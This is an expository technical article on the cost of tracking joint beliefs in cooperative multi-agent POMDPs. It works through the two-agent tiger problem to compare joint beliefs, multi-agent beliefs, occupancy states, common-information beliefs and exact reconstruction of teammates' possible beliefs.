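# The cost of tracking joint beliefs in cooperative multi-agent POMDPs

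## A team with one goal and separate observations

The agents in a cooperative team, which may be robots, sensors or computer programs, share one goal, but each observes only part of their environment. To act on everything its team knows, an agent has to work out what its teammates may have observed. Without communication, it can only list the possibilities, which multiply with each step and each additional teammate. If each agent receives one of two observations at every step, a teammate could have any of 1,024 different observation records after ten steps, and two teammates could have any of more than a million pairs of records.

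Oliehoek and Amato (2016), in *A Concise Introduction to Decentralized POMDPs*, give the example of two robots that clear trash from an office. One robot can carry a small can alone, but a large can takes both. The first robot notices that the large can beside it looks full. The second is too far away to see this, and the small can beside it looks empty. The second robot could cross the office and help, but it does not know what the first has seen. If the robots constantly told each other everything they saw, their messages would overload the office's wireless network and waste energy.

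The *state* is everything about the world that matters to the task at one moment. In this example, it is where the robots are, how full each can is, and how much charge each battery holds. An *action* is what an agent does in one time step. An *observation* is the reading its sensors then give, which may be wrong or incomplete. An agent's *history* is the sequence of actions it has taken and observations it has received, and is all it can use to choose its next action. The agent does not see the reward. Oliehoek, Spaan and Vlassis (2008), in *Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs*, rule out observing it because a reward could reveal something about the state that no sensor had picked up.

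### Belief, with a single agent

The standard model for a single agent is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The model consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a set of observations and three functions. T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a moves the world from state s to state s′. O(o | a, s′) is the probability of observing o after action a leads to state s′. R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s.

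A history gets longer at every step, which makes it awkward to plan with. The agent can plan just as well with a *belief*, a probability distribution over the states given everything in the history. A belief has one number per state however long the agent has been running. Two histories that lead to the same belief call for the same action, a result that Roth (2007), in *Execution-Time Communication Decisions for Coordination of Multi-Agent Teams*, traces to a 1965 paper by Åström.

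The agent does not need to keep the history in order to maintain the belief. After each action a and observation o, Bayes' rule turns the old belief b into the new belief b′:

b′(s′) = η · O(o | a, s′) · Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) · b(s)

The sum on the right is the predicted probability that the world is in s′ after the action, before the agent takes its observation o into account. The factor O(o | a, s′) then weights each state by the probability of observing o in that state after action a. The weighted values no longer add up to one, so the constant η rescales them. It equals one divided by the probability of observing o given a and b.

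### Several agents: the Dec-POMDP and the MPOMDP

The decentralized partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP, extends the model to a team. Bernstein, Givan, Immerman and colleagues (2002), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, defined it so that it becomes an ordinary POMDP again when the team has one member. Its parts are:

- a number of agents, n;
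- a finite set S of states, with a starting distribution b₀ (the 2002 definition had a single start state);
- for each agent i, a set Aᵢ of actions and a set Ωᵢ of observations;
- the transition function T(s′ | s, a), where a = ⟨a₁, …, aₙ⟩ is now the *joint action*, one action per agent;
- the observation function O(o | a, s′), where o = ⟨o₁, …, oₙ⟩ is the *joint observation*;
- the reward function R(s, a), which gives one number to the whole team;
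- a horizon (the number of steps) or a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less.

At every step, each agent picks its own action, the joint action changes the state, and the environment produces a joint observation. Agent i receives only its own component oᵢ and does not see the other agents' actions. The team aims to maximize expected total reward. New work still usually starts from this model. For example, *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) begins with a version in which each observation is a fixed function of the state.

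Roth also assumes that the agents' observations are independent given the state and the joint action, so the probability of a joint observation is the product of the individual probabilities. Many others share this assumption, including *Towards Optimal Performance and Action Consistency Guarantees in Dec-POMDPs with Inconsistent Beliefs* (2025). An agent can still use its own observation to guess what a teammate probably saw, because both observations depend on the same state.

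If all agents share their actions and observations immediately after every step, the model becomes a multiagent POMDP, or MPOMDP. Al-Husseini, Kochenderfer and Wray (2026) point out in *A Semi-Decentralized Approach to Multiagent Control* that the two models have the same components and differ only in their histories and policies. In an MPOMDP, every agent knows the *joint history*, which is the actions and observations of the whole team, so the team can plan as if it were one agent. Its *joint belief* is the distribution over states given the joint history. The update formula above computes this belief when a and o are the joint action and joint observation.

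In a Dec-POMDP, the joint history still determines a joint belief, but no agent has that history. Oliehoek and colleagues conclude that the agents cannot compute a joint belief while acting.

Roth cites a proof by Pynadath and Tambe that, when communication is free, no team does better by withholding observations than by sharing them all. The best result in the MPOMDP is therefore an upper bound for the Dec-POMDP. Real teams seldom have communication that is close to free. Roth worked on a team of four-legged soccer robots that, in 2002, initially had each robot broadcast everything it knew, 20 times a second. Messages took half a second on average to reach all teammates, and sometimes five seconds. The traffic overloaded the robots' operating system, and after a few minutes the robots slowed down and occasionally crashed.

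### A policy that every agent knows

A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions. In an MPOMDP, one joint policy π maps the joint belief to a joint action. In a Dec-POMDP, each agent has a policy that maps its own history to its own action, and the joint policy is the collection of these. Oliehoek and colleagues assume, as most of this literature does, that a planner uses the full model to work out the joint policy in advance and gives every agent the whole joint policy. Each agent then acts alone but knows its teammates' policies.

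Knowing its teammates' policies helps an agent infer what they have done. If the policies are deterministic, so that the same history always produces the same action, the agent can work out a teammate's past actions from any sequence of observations the teammate might have received. Only the observations remain to be guessed. Restricting the team to deterministic policies does not lower the best expected reward it can achieve, since every finite-horizon Dec-POMDP has at least one optimal joint policy that is deterministic.

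### The tiger problem

The two-agent tiger problem is small enough to work through by hand, and researchers have used it as a benchmark since Nair and colleagues introduced it in 2003. The figures here are Roth's.

Two agents face two doors, with a tiger behind one and a treasure behind the other. The two states, "tiger left" and "tiger right", each have probability 0.5 at the start. Each agent has three actions (open the left door, open the right door, or listen) and two observations (hearing the tiger on the left or on the right). If both agents listen, the tiger stays where it is, and each agent independently hears it on the correct side with probability 0.7. If either agent opens a door, the tiger is placed behind a random door, and each agent is equally likely to hear it on either side in that step.

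| Joint action | Team reward |
|---|---|
| Both open the treasure door | +20 |
| One opens the treasure door, the other listens | +9 |
| Both listen | −2 |
| Both open the tiger's door | −50 |
| They open different doors | −100 |
| One opens the tiger's door, the other listens | −101 |

The reward function penalizes disagreement. Opening the wrong door together carries half the penalty of opening different doors, even though one agent then finds the treasure. The agents also don't learn the outcome. As Oliehoek and colleagues remark, they do not notice when the tiger attacks them, and the game continues.

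An agent's belief about the doors therefore depends on what its teammate did, which is a problem if the agent does not know its teammate's policy. Suppose the agent has listened twice and heard "left" both times. If the teammate was listening too, the tiger is on the left with probability 0.845. If the teammate opened a door in the second step, the tiger has moved and the second sound gave no information, so the probability is 0.5.

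In the first step there is no such doubt. Both agents know the starting belief and the joint policy, and the policy's choice at an even belief is for both to listen. Each can be certain that the other did. Now one agent hears "left". Listening does not move the tiger, so the prediction part of the update leaves the belief at 0.5 and 0.5. The weights are

- tiger left: 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35
- tiger right: 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15

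The two values sum to 0.5, and dividing each by 0.5 gives 0.7 and 0.3. On its own evidence, the agent should assign probability 0.7 to the tiger being on the left.

The joint belief takes both agents' observations. If both hear "left", the weights are 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.245 for the left and 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.045 for the right. They sum to 0.29, which is the probability that both agents hear "left", and 0.245 / 0.29 = 0.845. If the agents hear different sides, both weights are 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.105 and the joint belief goes back to 0.5. There are four cases in all:

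| Agent 1 hears | Agent 2 hears | Probability | Joint belief that the tiger is on the left |
|---|---|---|---|
| left | left | 0.29 | 0.845 |
| left | right | 0.21 | 0.5 |
| right | left | 0.21 | 0.5 |
| right | right | 0.29 | 0.155 |

Agent 1 heard "left", so it can rule out the last two rows. Rescaling the probabilities of the first two gives 0.58 and 0.42. Given what agent 1 knows, the joint belief is 0.845 with probability 0.58 and 0.5 with probability 0.42, and it can't tell which. Its own belief of 0.7 is the average of the two (0.58 × 0.845 + 0.42 × 0.5), which is not a value the joint belief can take.

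The best action differs between the two values. If both agents open the right-hand door at a joint belief of 0.845, their expected immediate reward is 0.845 × 20 − 0.155 × 50, or about +9. At a joint belief of 0.5 it is −15, so listening again, with a reward of −2, is much better. Roth chose a hearing accuracy of 0.7 so that a team with shared observations would open a door after one matching pair, but agent 1 cannot tell whether the pair matched.

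Suppose each agent gambles that the other heard the same sound and opens the door opposite the one it heard. With probability 0.49 both heard correctly and the team gets +20. With probability 0.09 both heard wrong and it gets −50. With probability 0.42 they open different doors and it gets −100. The average reward is −36.7. A team that pooled its observations, opening a door when they matched and listening when they differed, would average about +4.5 in the same step.

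The gap stays large over a longer run. In *Efficient Multiagent Planning via Shared Action Suggestions*, Asmar and Kochenderfer (2024) simulated the two-agent problem 2,000 times for 50 steps each, with a discount factor of 0.9. Teams that shared all observations averaged 59.5. The best published result Asmar and Kochenderfer found for agents that cannot communicate is 13.5. Teams averaged −68.1 when each agent acted on its own observations and followed a policy that assumed it also controlled its teammate. These scores are not directly comparable with the hand calculation above. Asmar and Kochenderfer worked mainly from the original specifications of their test problems, and in the usual tiger problem, as Oliehoek and colleagues describe it, an agent hears correctly 85 percent of the time. Agents that hear more accurately agree more often, so each has less to guess about the other.

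## Choosing which belief to track

Researchers use "belief" for several different objects, sometimes under the same name. Al-Husseini and colleagues use "multiagent belief" for the joint belief, the distribution over states given the joint history. In *Improved Memory-Bounded Dynamic Programming for Decentralized POMDPs* (2012), Seuken and Zilberstein use "multiagent belief state" for a larger object, one agent's distribution over states and its teammates' policies. In *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem* (2011), an agent's "belief state" can be the whole sequence of observations and messages it has received, with no probabilities.

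The tiger problem after one step is small enough to show how these objects differ. Both agents have listened, and each has heard the tiger on one side, correctly with probability 0.7. The tiger may be behind either door and each agent may have heard either side, so there are eight cases:

| Agent 1 hears | Agent 2 hears | Tiger left | Tiger right |
|---|---|---|---|
| left | left | 0.245 | 0.045 |
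| left | right | 0.105 | 0.105 |
| right | left | 0.105 | 0.105 |
| right | right | 0.045 | 0.245 |

We can compute every kind of belief about this step from these eight numbers by keeping the entries that fit what someone knows, rescaling them to sum to one, and adding together those that differ only in ways that don't matter.

### Beliefs over states alone

An agent's own belief is its distribution over states given its own history, so it has |S| numbers. Agent 1 heard "left", so it keeps the top two rows, and their columns give the 0.7 and 0.3 found earlier.

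The agent can compute this belief while acting if it knows or assumes what its teammates did. The belief is a reasonable basis for estimating the state or proposing an action to the team, and in some problems it is enough to act on. Asmar and Kochenderfer point out that a team can sometimes follow a leader whose observations are informative enough. Their example is the Broadcast Channel problem, in which two nodes share a channel and should not both send at once.

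The joint belief uses a single row of the table. If both agents heard "left" and told each other, that is the top row, which gives 0.845 and 0.155. This belief also has |S| numbers, but an agent can compute it only if it receives every agent's actions and observations.

A team that shares all its information needs to track only the joint belief, a distribution over states. This belief is enough to compute the expected reward of any joint action. It can also be updated using only the joint action and the next joint observation. Every agent computes the same joint belief, so each can look up the same joint action and carry out its own part.

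This argument fails for agents that act on private histories. Suppose the policy is to listen once and then open the door opposite the sound. At the start the joint belief is 0.5 and both agents listen, for a reward of −2. If they hear the sound on different sides, the joint belief is 0.5 again, but they open different doors and the team gets −100. The joint action changes even though the joint belief is the same, because each agent chooses its action from its own history.

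To predict what the team will do, a tracker needs the teammates' possible histories and the policies that turn those histories into actions. It needs the policies even if it tracks only the state, because the teammates' actions affect where the tiger is.

Joint beliefs are still useful for planning before the agents start. Seuken and Zilberstein's algorithm builds policies backwards from the last step. At each stage, it uses simple heuristic policies to generate joint beliefs that the team might plausibly reach, then keeps the policies that score best at those beliefs. Choosing policies this way is a heuristic, because the agents will not know the joint belief when they act. Even so, an earlier version of the algorithm handled the two-agent tiger problem over 100,000 steps.

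### Possible beliefs and possible joint beliefs

In Asmar and Kochenderfer's method, each agent keeps a list of the beliefs each teammate might hold. After one step, agent 1's list for agent 2 has two entries. Agent 2 assigns probability 0.7 to the tiger being on the left if it heard "left", and 0.3 if it heard "right". Agent 1 can make this list without any message because it needs only the model, the past joint action and the observations agent 2 could have received. If agent 1 does not know the past joint action, it has to include the beliefs that could result from every action the agents might have taken, which makes the list longer.

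Asmar and Kochenderfer give each agent a *surrogate policy* for every teammate, which models how that teammate chooses actions from its belief. Agent 1 can apply its surrogate policy for agent 2 to each entry in the list to see which action agent 2 would favor in that case. If agent 2 then suggests an action, agent 1 can delete the entries that are inconsistent with that action.

A plain list does not record how probable its entries are, or how agent 2's observation relates to the state given what agent 1 has heard. To form a joint belief, an agent has to combine the list with its own information, and both the lists and the combinations grow exponentially.

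The distribution over possible joint beliefs gives each one a probability. The two middle rows of the table lead to the same joint belief, so after one step the joint belief is 0.845 with probability 0.29, 0.5 with probability 0.42 and 0.155 with probability 0.29.

This calculation uses no private information, so both agents can do it and get the same answer. Roth's algorithm therefore uses this distribution to choose actions and decide when to communicate.

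Agent 1 heard "left" and could use that to narrow the distribution to 0.845 and 0.5. But if agent 2 heard "right", it would narrow the same distribution to 0.155 and 0.5. The agents would then have different distributions and could choose actions that do not match.

Merging the middle rows also loses information about which agent heard "left". This does no harm if the agents ignore their private observations until they share them, but an agent needs to keep the rows separate if its teammate acts on private observations.

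### The multi-agent belief

The multi-agent belief does keep them apart. It is one agent's joint distribution over the state and its teammates' histories. Agent 1, having heard "left", keeps the top two rows and rescales them without adding anything up:

| | Tiger left | Tiger right |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 2 heard left | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| Agent 2 heard right | 0.21 | 0.21 |

Adding down the columns gives agent 1's own belief, 0.7 and 0.3. Adding along the rows gives the probabilities that agent 2 heard left or right, 0.58 and 0.42. Rescaling either row to sum to 1 gives the joint belief when agent 2 heard that sound.

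Agent i updates this belief by Bayes' rule, much as a single agent would. Write h₋ᵢ for the teammates' histories, o₋ᵢ for their new observations and π₋ᵢ for their policies. Then

b′ᵢ(s′, h₋ᵢo₋ᵢ) = η · O(oᵢ, o₋ᵢ | a, s′) · Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) · bᵢ(s, h₋ᵢ), where a = ⟨aᵢ, π₋ᵢ(h₋ᵢ)⟩

The last part depends on the teammates' policies. Each possible history implies its own joint action, so the state can evolve differently in each row of the table.

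The policies also matter for choosing an action. After hearing "left", agent 1 believes with probability 0.7 that the tiger is behind the left-hand door, but its best action depends on what agent 2 will do, even if only the next step's reward counts. If agent 2 will listen whatever it heard, agent 1 should listen too, for a reward of −2, because opening the right-hand door alone would give −24 on average. If agent 2 will open the right-hand door whatever it heard, agent 1 should open it too, for an average of −1, because listening would give −24 on average.

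An agent needs a joint distribution over states and its teammate's histories, not just a separate distribution over each. Suppose agent 2 will open the right-hand door if it heard "left" and listen if it heard "right". The table compares agent 1's expected reward under the multi-agent belief with its expected reward if it treats the tiger's position and agent 2's observation as independent.

| Agent 1's action | With the multi-agent belief | Treating them as independent |
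|---|---|---|
| Listen | −5.5 | −14.8 |
| Open the right-hand door | −14.0 | −10.7 |
| Open the left-hand door | −77.3 | −86.6 |

Agent 1 should listen. Agent 2 usually opens the right-hand door when the tiger is on the left, so agent 1 does fairly well by listening and leaving the door to agent 2. Under the independence assumption, agent 1 would open the door itself, because the separate distributions lose the connection between the tiger's position and agent 2's action.

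When the policies are deterministic and known, it is enough to record observations. If each of the n agents has |Ω| possible observations, the multi-agent belief then has |S| · |Ω|⁽ⁿ⁻¹⁾ᵗ numbers after t steps. In the tiger problem, that is four numbers after one step and 2,048 after ten.

Planners often use a different form that replaces teammates' histories with their remaining policies. In the tiger problem, an agent with one decision left has three possible remaining policies, one for each action. With two decisions left it has 27, because each policy specifies a first action and then an action for each of two observations. With three left it has 2,187. The history form grows with the number of steps taken, while the policy form grows with the number remaining. An agent that tracks its team while acting would normally use histories. A planner that works backwards from the last step has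 not yet chosen the early part of the policy, so it uses the policy form.

Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2025), in *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL*, treat the two forms as equivalent and state that computing the multi-agent belief exactly is NEXP-complete, a class of problems that probably take doubly exponential time. The result they cite, by Bernstein and colleagues, is about finding the best joint policy. Once the policy is fixed, an agent can compute the belief without searching, by applying the formula above to every entry of the table. This is difficult because the table becomes very large.

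The multi-agent belief also summarizes an agent's own history. If the teammates' policies are fixed, the agent can pick its best reply from this belief alone. Oliehoek, in *Sufficient Plan-Time Statistics for Decentralized POMDPs*, notes that nobody knows of a more compact summary of an individual history that works without fixing those policies. However, if choosing that reply while acting makes the agent depart from the policy its teammates expect, their beliefs about it become wrong.

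### The occupancy state

The table of eight numbers at the start is an *occupancy state*, the probability distribution over states and joint histories that results from a starting belief and a joint policy. The term comes from Dibangoye, Amato and colleagues, in *Optimally Solving Dec-POMDPs as Continuous-State MDPs*. They describe it from the viewpoint of a central planner who knows the agents' policies but sees none of their actions or observations.

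At each step, the planner chooses a *decision rule* for each agent, which maps every history the agent might have to an action. The next occupancy state follows deterministically from the current one and the decision rules, because the table already covers every observation the agents could receive. Dibangoye and colleagues prove that planning over occupancy states is equivalent to solving the original Dec-POMDP, and that the best achievable value is a piecewise linear and convex function of the occupancy state. The same is true of the value as a function of the belief in a POMDP, so POMDP algorithms can be adapted.

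Oliehoek reached a similar result and showed that, for deterministic policies, it is enough to record observation histories without the actions. Different past policies can lead to the same distribution, so a planner has to consider what to do next only once for each distribution. In the tiger problem, the nine possible joint actions in the first step lead to only two distributions. If both agents listen, the result is the table above. If either opens a door, the problem resets and all eight entries are 0.125. Oliehoek counted 729 joint policies for the first two steps, which lead to 20 distributions, and 4.78 million for the first three, which lead to 4,520.

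The saving depends on the problem. In a firefighting problem, all 729 two-step policies led to different distributions. Storing the distributions also takes memory. In the recycling problem, the three-step count ran out of memory at its two-gigabyte limit.

An occupancy state has |S| · |Ω|ⁿᵗ numbers, or about two million in the tiger problem after ten steps. Any agent that knows the joint policy could compute it, but its own observations do not change it. To act, the agent would have to keep the entries that match its own history, which gives its multi-agent belief. The method also needs the transition and observation probabilities. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, therefore classes it as an exact planning method that becomes a learning method only under extra assumptions.

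### The belief given common information

Many teams share some of their information and keep the rest private. In *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing*, Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis (2012) handle this case by imagining a coordinator who knows only the information that all the agents share. The coordinator gives each agent a *prescription*, a rule that maps the agent's private information to an action. The *common-information belief* is the coordinator's distribution over the state and everyone's private information. The agents don't need a real coordinator, because each of them has the common information and can do the same calculation.

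In the tiger problem, the size of the common-information belief depends on how much the agents have told each other. If they have said nothing, they share only the model, the starting belief and the policy, so the common-information belief is the occupancy state, which has eight numbers. If agent 1 announces that it heard "left", the belief shrinks to four numbers, 0.49, 0.21, 0.09 and 0.21. These are agent 1's multi-agent belief, which agent 2 can now compute too. If agent 2 also announces that it heard "left", the belief shrinks to the joint belief, which has two numbers, 0.845 and 0.155.

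The number of options falls at the same time. An agent with one private observation has nine possible prescriptions, because each prescription assigns one of three actions to each of the two sounds. The coordinator chooses from 81 pairs of prescriptions when neither agent has made an announcement, 27 after agent 1's announcement, and the nine joint actions after both agents' announcements.

The approach suits teams whose messages arrive late. *Decentralized stochastic control* (2013) lists delayed and periodic sharing among the cases that earlier versions of the approach covered. If every observation reaches the whole team after k steps, each agent can compute the joint belief as it stood k steps ago, and only each agent's last k observations are private. Oliehoek shows that a planner then needs only a distribution over the state and the last k joint observations. In the tiger problem with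 a delay of one step, that distribution has eight entries at every step, however long the agents run.

### Nested beliefs and how a shared policy avoids them

So far we have assumed that each agent knows its teammates' policies. Without that knowledge, agent 1 would have to work out what agent 2 believes and wants to predict its actions. Agent 2's choice depends on what it expects agent 1 to do, so agent 1 would need a belief about agent 2's belief about agent 1, and so on without end.

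Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi built this kind of reasoning into the interactive POMDP (I-POMDP). In *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (2011), an agent's belief covers the physical environment and the other agents, including their preferences, capabilities and beliefs. The modeler limits how deeply these beliefs are nested to keep the calculation finite. A level-0 belief covers only physical states. In *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (2014), an agent at level l models the other agent as reasoning at level l − 1.

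The first few levels are easy to compute in the tiger problem. At level 0, agent 1 has heard "left" and assigns probability 0.7 to the tiger being on the left. At level 1, it also considers agent 2's probability that the tiger is on the left, which is 0.7 with probability 0.58 and 0.3 with probability 0.42. At level 2, it considers what agent 2 thinks agent 1 heard. If agent 2 heard "left", it assigns probability 0.58 to agent 1 having heard "left", and if it heard "right", it assigns 0.42. The average over what agent 2 might have heard is about 0.51, although agent 1 knows for certain that it heard "left".

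When both agents have the model, the starting belief and the joint policy, and each knows that the other has them, agent 2's history determines everything agent 2 believes, including its beliefs about agent 1's beliefs, and so on. Agent 1 therefore needs only a distribution over agent 2's possible histories, since the higher levels of belief add no information. It can use agent 2's policy to look up the action agent 2 would take after each history. Oliehoek and colleagues identify the infinite recursion of beliefs as the problem with modeling each agent separately, and adopt the Dec-POMDP, where one planner chooses all the policies.

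This works only if the teammates follow the policies that the agent has for them. In Asmar and Kochenderfer's experiments they do, because a central planner computes every policy in advance and the surrogate policies are exact copies. An agent may not know the policy of a person or of a robot from another manufacturer, in which case it has to guess the policy or reason about the partner's beliefs to some limited depth. I-POMDPs also apply to agents with different goals, where there may be no joint policy for everyone to follow.

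### Which belief to use

The last column shows how many numbers an agent or planner would have to store in the two-agent tiger problem after one step and after ten. The counts assume deterministic policies that every agent knows, and no merging or pruning.

| Purpose | Belief to track | Who can compute it | Numbers after 1 step; 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate the state from one agent's evidence | The agent's own belief | That agent | 2; 2 |
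| Choose joint actions when the team shares everything | Joint belief | Every agent | 2; 2 |
| Find which beliefs fit a teammate's message | List of the teammate's possible beliefs | Any teammate that has its policy | 4; 2,048 |
| Choose a joint action, or decide whether to communicate, without using private observations | Distribution over possible joint beliefs | Every agent, with the same result | 12; about 3.1 million |
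| Choose one agent's action when its teammates follow known policies | Multi-agent belief | That agent | 4; 2,048 |
| Plan the whole team's policies in advance | Occupancy state | A planner, or any agent with the joint policy | 8; about 2.1 million |
| Act when the team shares only part of its information | Common-information belief | Every agent, with the same result | 2 to 8; 2 to about 2.1 million |
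| Predict an agent whose policy is unknown | Nested beliefs | One agent, to a chosen depth | Depends on the depth and on the models considered |

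## Listing and combining teammates' possible beliefs exactly

An agent cannot compute the joint belief without its teammates' observations, but it can compute every joint belief those observations might have produced. Asmar and Kochenderfer call this *exact reconstruction*. They describe it as theoretically possible, but they used an approximation in their experiments because the calculation grows so quickly.

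The tracking agent, agent i, repeats three steps after every joint action:

1. For each teammate, it extends the list of histories that the teammate might have.
2. It forms every combination of entries, taking one from each list.
3. It uses Bayes' rule to update the joint belief that belongs to each combination.

To act on the result, agent i also needs the probability of each combination. Asmar and Kochenderfer's update formula doesn't give these probabilities, but agent i can get them from the same calculation.

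### Extending one teammate's list

Agent i's list for teammate j starts with a single entry, because all the agents begin with the same belief and an empty history. Each entry contains one history that j might have and the belief j would hold given that history. After every step, agent i replaces each entry with |Ωⱼ| new ones, one for each observation j could have received, and updates the belief in each.

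To update these beliefs, agent i needs to know the joint action. Agent i knows it in Asmar and Kochenderfer's algorithm because one agent announces the joint action and the others carry it out. The list then has |Ωⱼ|ᵗ entries after t steps. In the tiger problem, where each agent hears one of two sounds, the list has 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 entries after the first five steps.

Several entries can hold the same belief. If the whole team has listened five times, agent j's belief depends only on how many times it heard "left", so the 32 histories lead to six possible probabilities that the tiger is on the left: 0.986, 0.927, 0.7, 0.3, 0.073 and 0.014. Exact reconstruction still uses the histories, because Bayes' rule requires the observations themselves, which a belief does not include.

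The list grows faster if agent i doesn't know what its teammates did. Asmar and Kochenderfer then multiply |Ωⱼ| by a product of the numbers of actions, but they print that product with inconsistent indices. In one place the index under the product does not match the index on the action sets. In another, j stands both for the teammate whose list is growing and for every agent in the product. The product should cover the actions that agent i does not know. Agent i knows its own action and nobody else's, so the factor for each step is

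|Ωⱼ| × (the product of |Aₖ| over every agent k other than i)

Asmar and Kochenderfer illustrate the growth with three agents that each have two actions and three observations. One entry becomes 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 entries in a single step, compared with three if agent i knows the joint action. Using agent i's actions instead of j's in the product would give the same answer here because every agent has two actions, but it would be wrong if i and j had different numbers of actions.

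In the two-agent tiger problem the factor is 2 × 3 = 6:

| Steps | Entries if agent i knows the joint action | Entries if it does not know its teammate's actions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 6 |
| 2 | 4 | 36 |
| 5 | 32 | 7,776 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 60,466,176 |

This count assumes that teammate j learns the joint action before it updates its own belief, even though agent i does not. If every agent knows only its own actions, agent i should list j's actions and observations, which gives |Aⱼ| · |Ωⱼ| possibilities per step. Oliehoek and colleagues count individual histories this way. The two counts agree for two agents but not for larger teams. In a three-agent tiger problem, Asmar and Kochenderfer's factor is 2 × 3 × 3 = 18, while the number of individual histories grows by a factor of 6 each step.

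The larger lists would also produce inconsistent combinations. After one step, pairing agent 2's 18 entries with agent 3's 18 gives 324 pairs, and in most of them the two entries give different actions for agent 2 or agent 3. Only 36 pairs are consistent, the same number that individual histories would give (6 × 6).

An agent that knows its teammates' deterministic policies avoids this extra growth, so its lists again grow by a factor of |Ωⱼ|. The remaining calculations here use that factor.

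### Combining the lists and updating the joint beliefs

A combination c contains one possible history for each teammate. Together with agent i's own history, which agent i knows, it forms a complete joint history and so determines exactly one joint belief. The probability of state s under that belief is b(s | c).

After the team takes joint action a, agent i receives its own observation oᵢ. It then considers every set of observations o₋ᵢ that its teammates could have received, and for each one computes

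b′(s′ | c, o₋ᵢ) = η · O(oᵢ, o₋ᵢ | a, s′) · Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) · b(s | c)

This is the ordinary belief update with a joint action and a joint observation. Agent i has received oᵢ and is supposing o₋ᵢ, its teammates' observations. Wu, Zilberstein and Chen (2009), in *Multi-Agent Online Planning with Communication*, apply the same update to a set of joint histories and call it straightforward.

Suppose three agents play the tiger problem with the same hearing accuracy of 0.7. All three listen once, and agent 1 hears "left". Its lists for agents 2 and 3 have two entries each, so there are four combinations. If both teammates heard "left" too, the two weights in Bayes' rule are

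- tiger left: 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.1715
- tiger right: 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.0135

They sum to 0.185, and 0.1715 / 0.185 = 0.927. The other combinations work the same way:

| Agent 2 heard | Agent 3 heard | Sum of the two weights | Joint belief that the tiger is on the left |
|---|---|---|---|
| left | left | 0.185 | 0.927 |
| left | right | 0.105 | 0.7 |
| right | left | 0.105 | 0.7 |
| right | right | 0.105 | 0.3 |

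One of these rows describes what the teammates really heard, so the true joint belief is in the table. At the next step, each row produces four new rows, one for each pair of sounds that agents 2 and 3 might hear.

### Finding the probability of each combination

Agent 1 does not know which row is the true one, so it needs a probability for each. The third column of the table gives the probability of the three observations in each row, which agent 1 already computed to rescale the joint belief. The four entries sum to 0.5, the probability that agent 1 hears "left". Dividing each entry by 0.5 gives row probabilities of 0.37, 0.21, 0.21 and 0.21.

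In general, let w(c) be the probability of combination c given everything agent i has done and observed. The update has two parts. First, for every combination and every possible o₋ᵢ, agent i multiplies

w(c) · P(oᵢ, o₋ᵢ | c, a), where P(oᵢ, o₋ᵢ | c, a) = Σₛ′ O(oᵢ, o₋ᵢ | a, s′) · Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) · b(s | c)

The agent then divides each product by the sum of all the products. P(oᵢ, o₋ᵢ | c, a) is 1/η from the belief update, so computing the weights takes almost no extra computation. The agent has to keep this number after rescaling the joint belief so that it can weigh the combinations.

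In the two-agent problem, both agents listen for two steps, and agent 1 hears "left" and then "right". After the first step, agent 1's updated belief gives probability 0.58 to agent 2 having heard "left" and 0.42 to agent 2 having heard "right".

| Agent 2 heard | Weight after step 1 | Probability of step 2's observations | Weight after step 2 | Joint belief that the tiger is on the left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
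| left, left | 0.58 | 0.210 | 0.29 | 0.845 |
| left, right | 0.58 | 0.152 | 0.21 | 0.5 |
| right, left | 0.42 | 0.210 | 0.21 | 0.5 |
| right, right | 0.42 | 0.290 | 0.29 | 0.155 |

In the top row, 0.58 × 0.21 = 0.1218. The four products sum to 0.42, and 0.1218 / 0.42 = 0.29.

Oliehoek and colleagues compute the same weights differently. They compute the probability of every joint history from the starting belief, given the policy. To find the weights for agent i, we keep the joint histories that contain agent i's own history and rescale their probabilities to sum to one. This takes more work than updating the weights at each step, because it also covers the many histories that agent i knows it did not have.

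If agent i observes its teammates' actions and knows their policies, it also multiplies each weight by the probability that those policies would choose those actions after the histories in c. With deterministic policies this probability is 1 or 0, and a 0 removes the combination. A message about a teammate's intended action can remove combinations in the same way.

The weights on the combinations can change agent 1's decision. After one step of the two-agent problem, agent 1 has two combinations, with joint beliefs 0.845 and 0.5. Suppose agent 2 will carry out whatever joint action agent 1 picks, and only the next reward counts. If both agents open the right-hand door, the expected reward is +9.1 at a joint belief of 0.845 and −15 at 0.5. With the correct weights of 0.58 and 0.42, the average is −1.0, so agent 1 would open the door rather than listen, which gives −2. With equal weights, the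 average is −2.9 and agent 1 would listen.

Asmar and Kochenderfer use counts instead of probabilities. The count for a belief grows as more histories lead to it. They add the counts of the entries in each combination, and the agent acts on the estimated joint belief with the highest total. They call this a heuristic and suggest selection based on histories as a possible improvement.

The counts do not depend on what the tracking agent has observed. Suppose two agents have listened five times, agent 1 has heard "left" every time, and no message has shortened its list of agent 2's possible beliefs. The counts are highest, and equal, for agent 2 having heard "left" two or three times, but the correct probabilities are 0.13 for two and 0.31 for three. The most probable number is four, at 0.36. In Asmar and Kochenderfer's algorithm, messages usually remove many of the wrong beliefs before the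 counts matter.

*Many Agent Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Observability* (2021) represents an agent's belief about N others as N separate distributions, each over the |Mⱼ| models that another agent might have, instead of one distribution over |Mⱼ|ᴺ combinations of models. With seven teammates and 32 possible models for each, the belief consists of 224 probabilities instead of about 34 billion.

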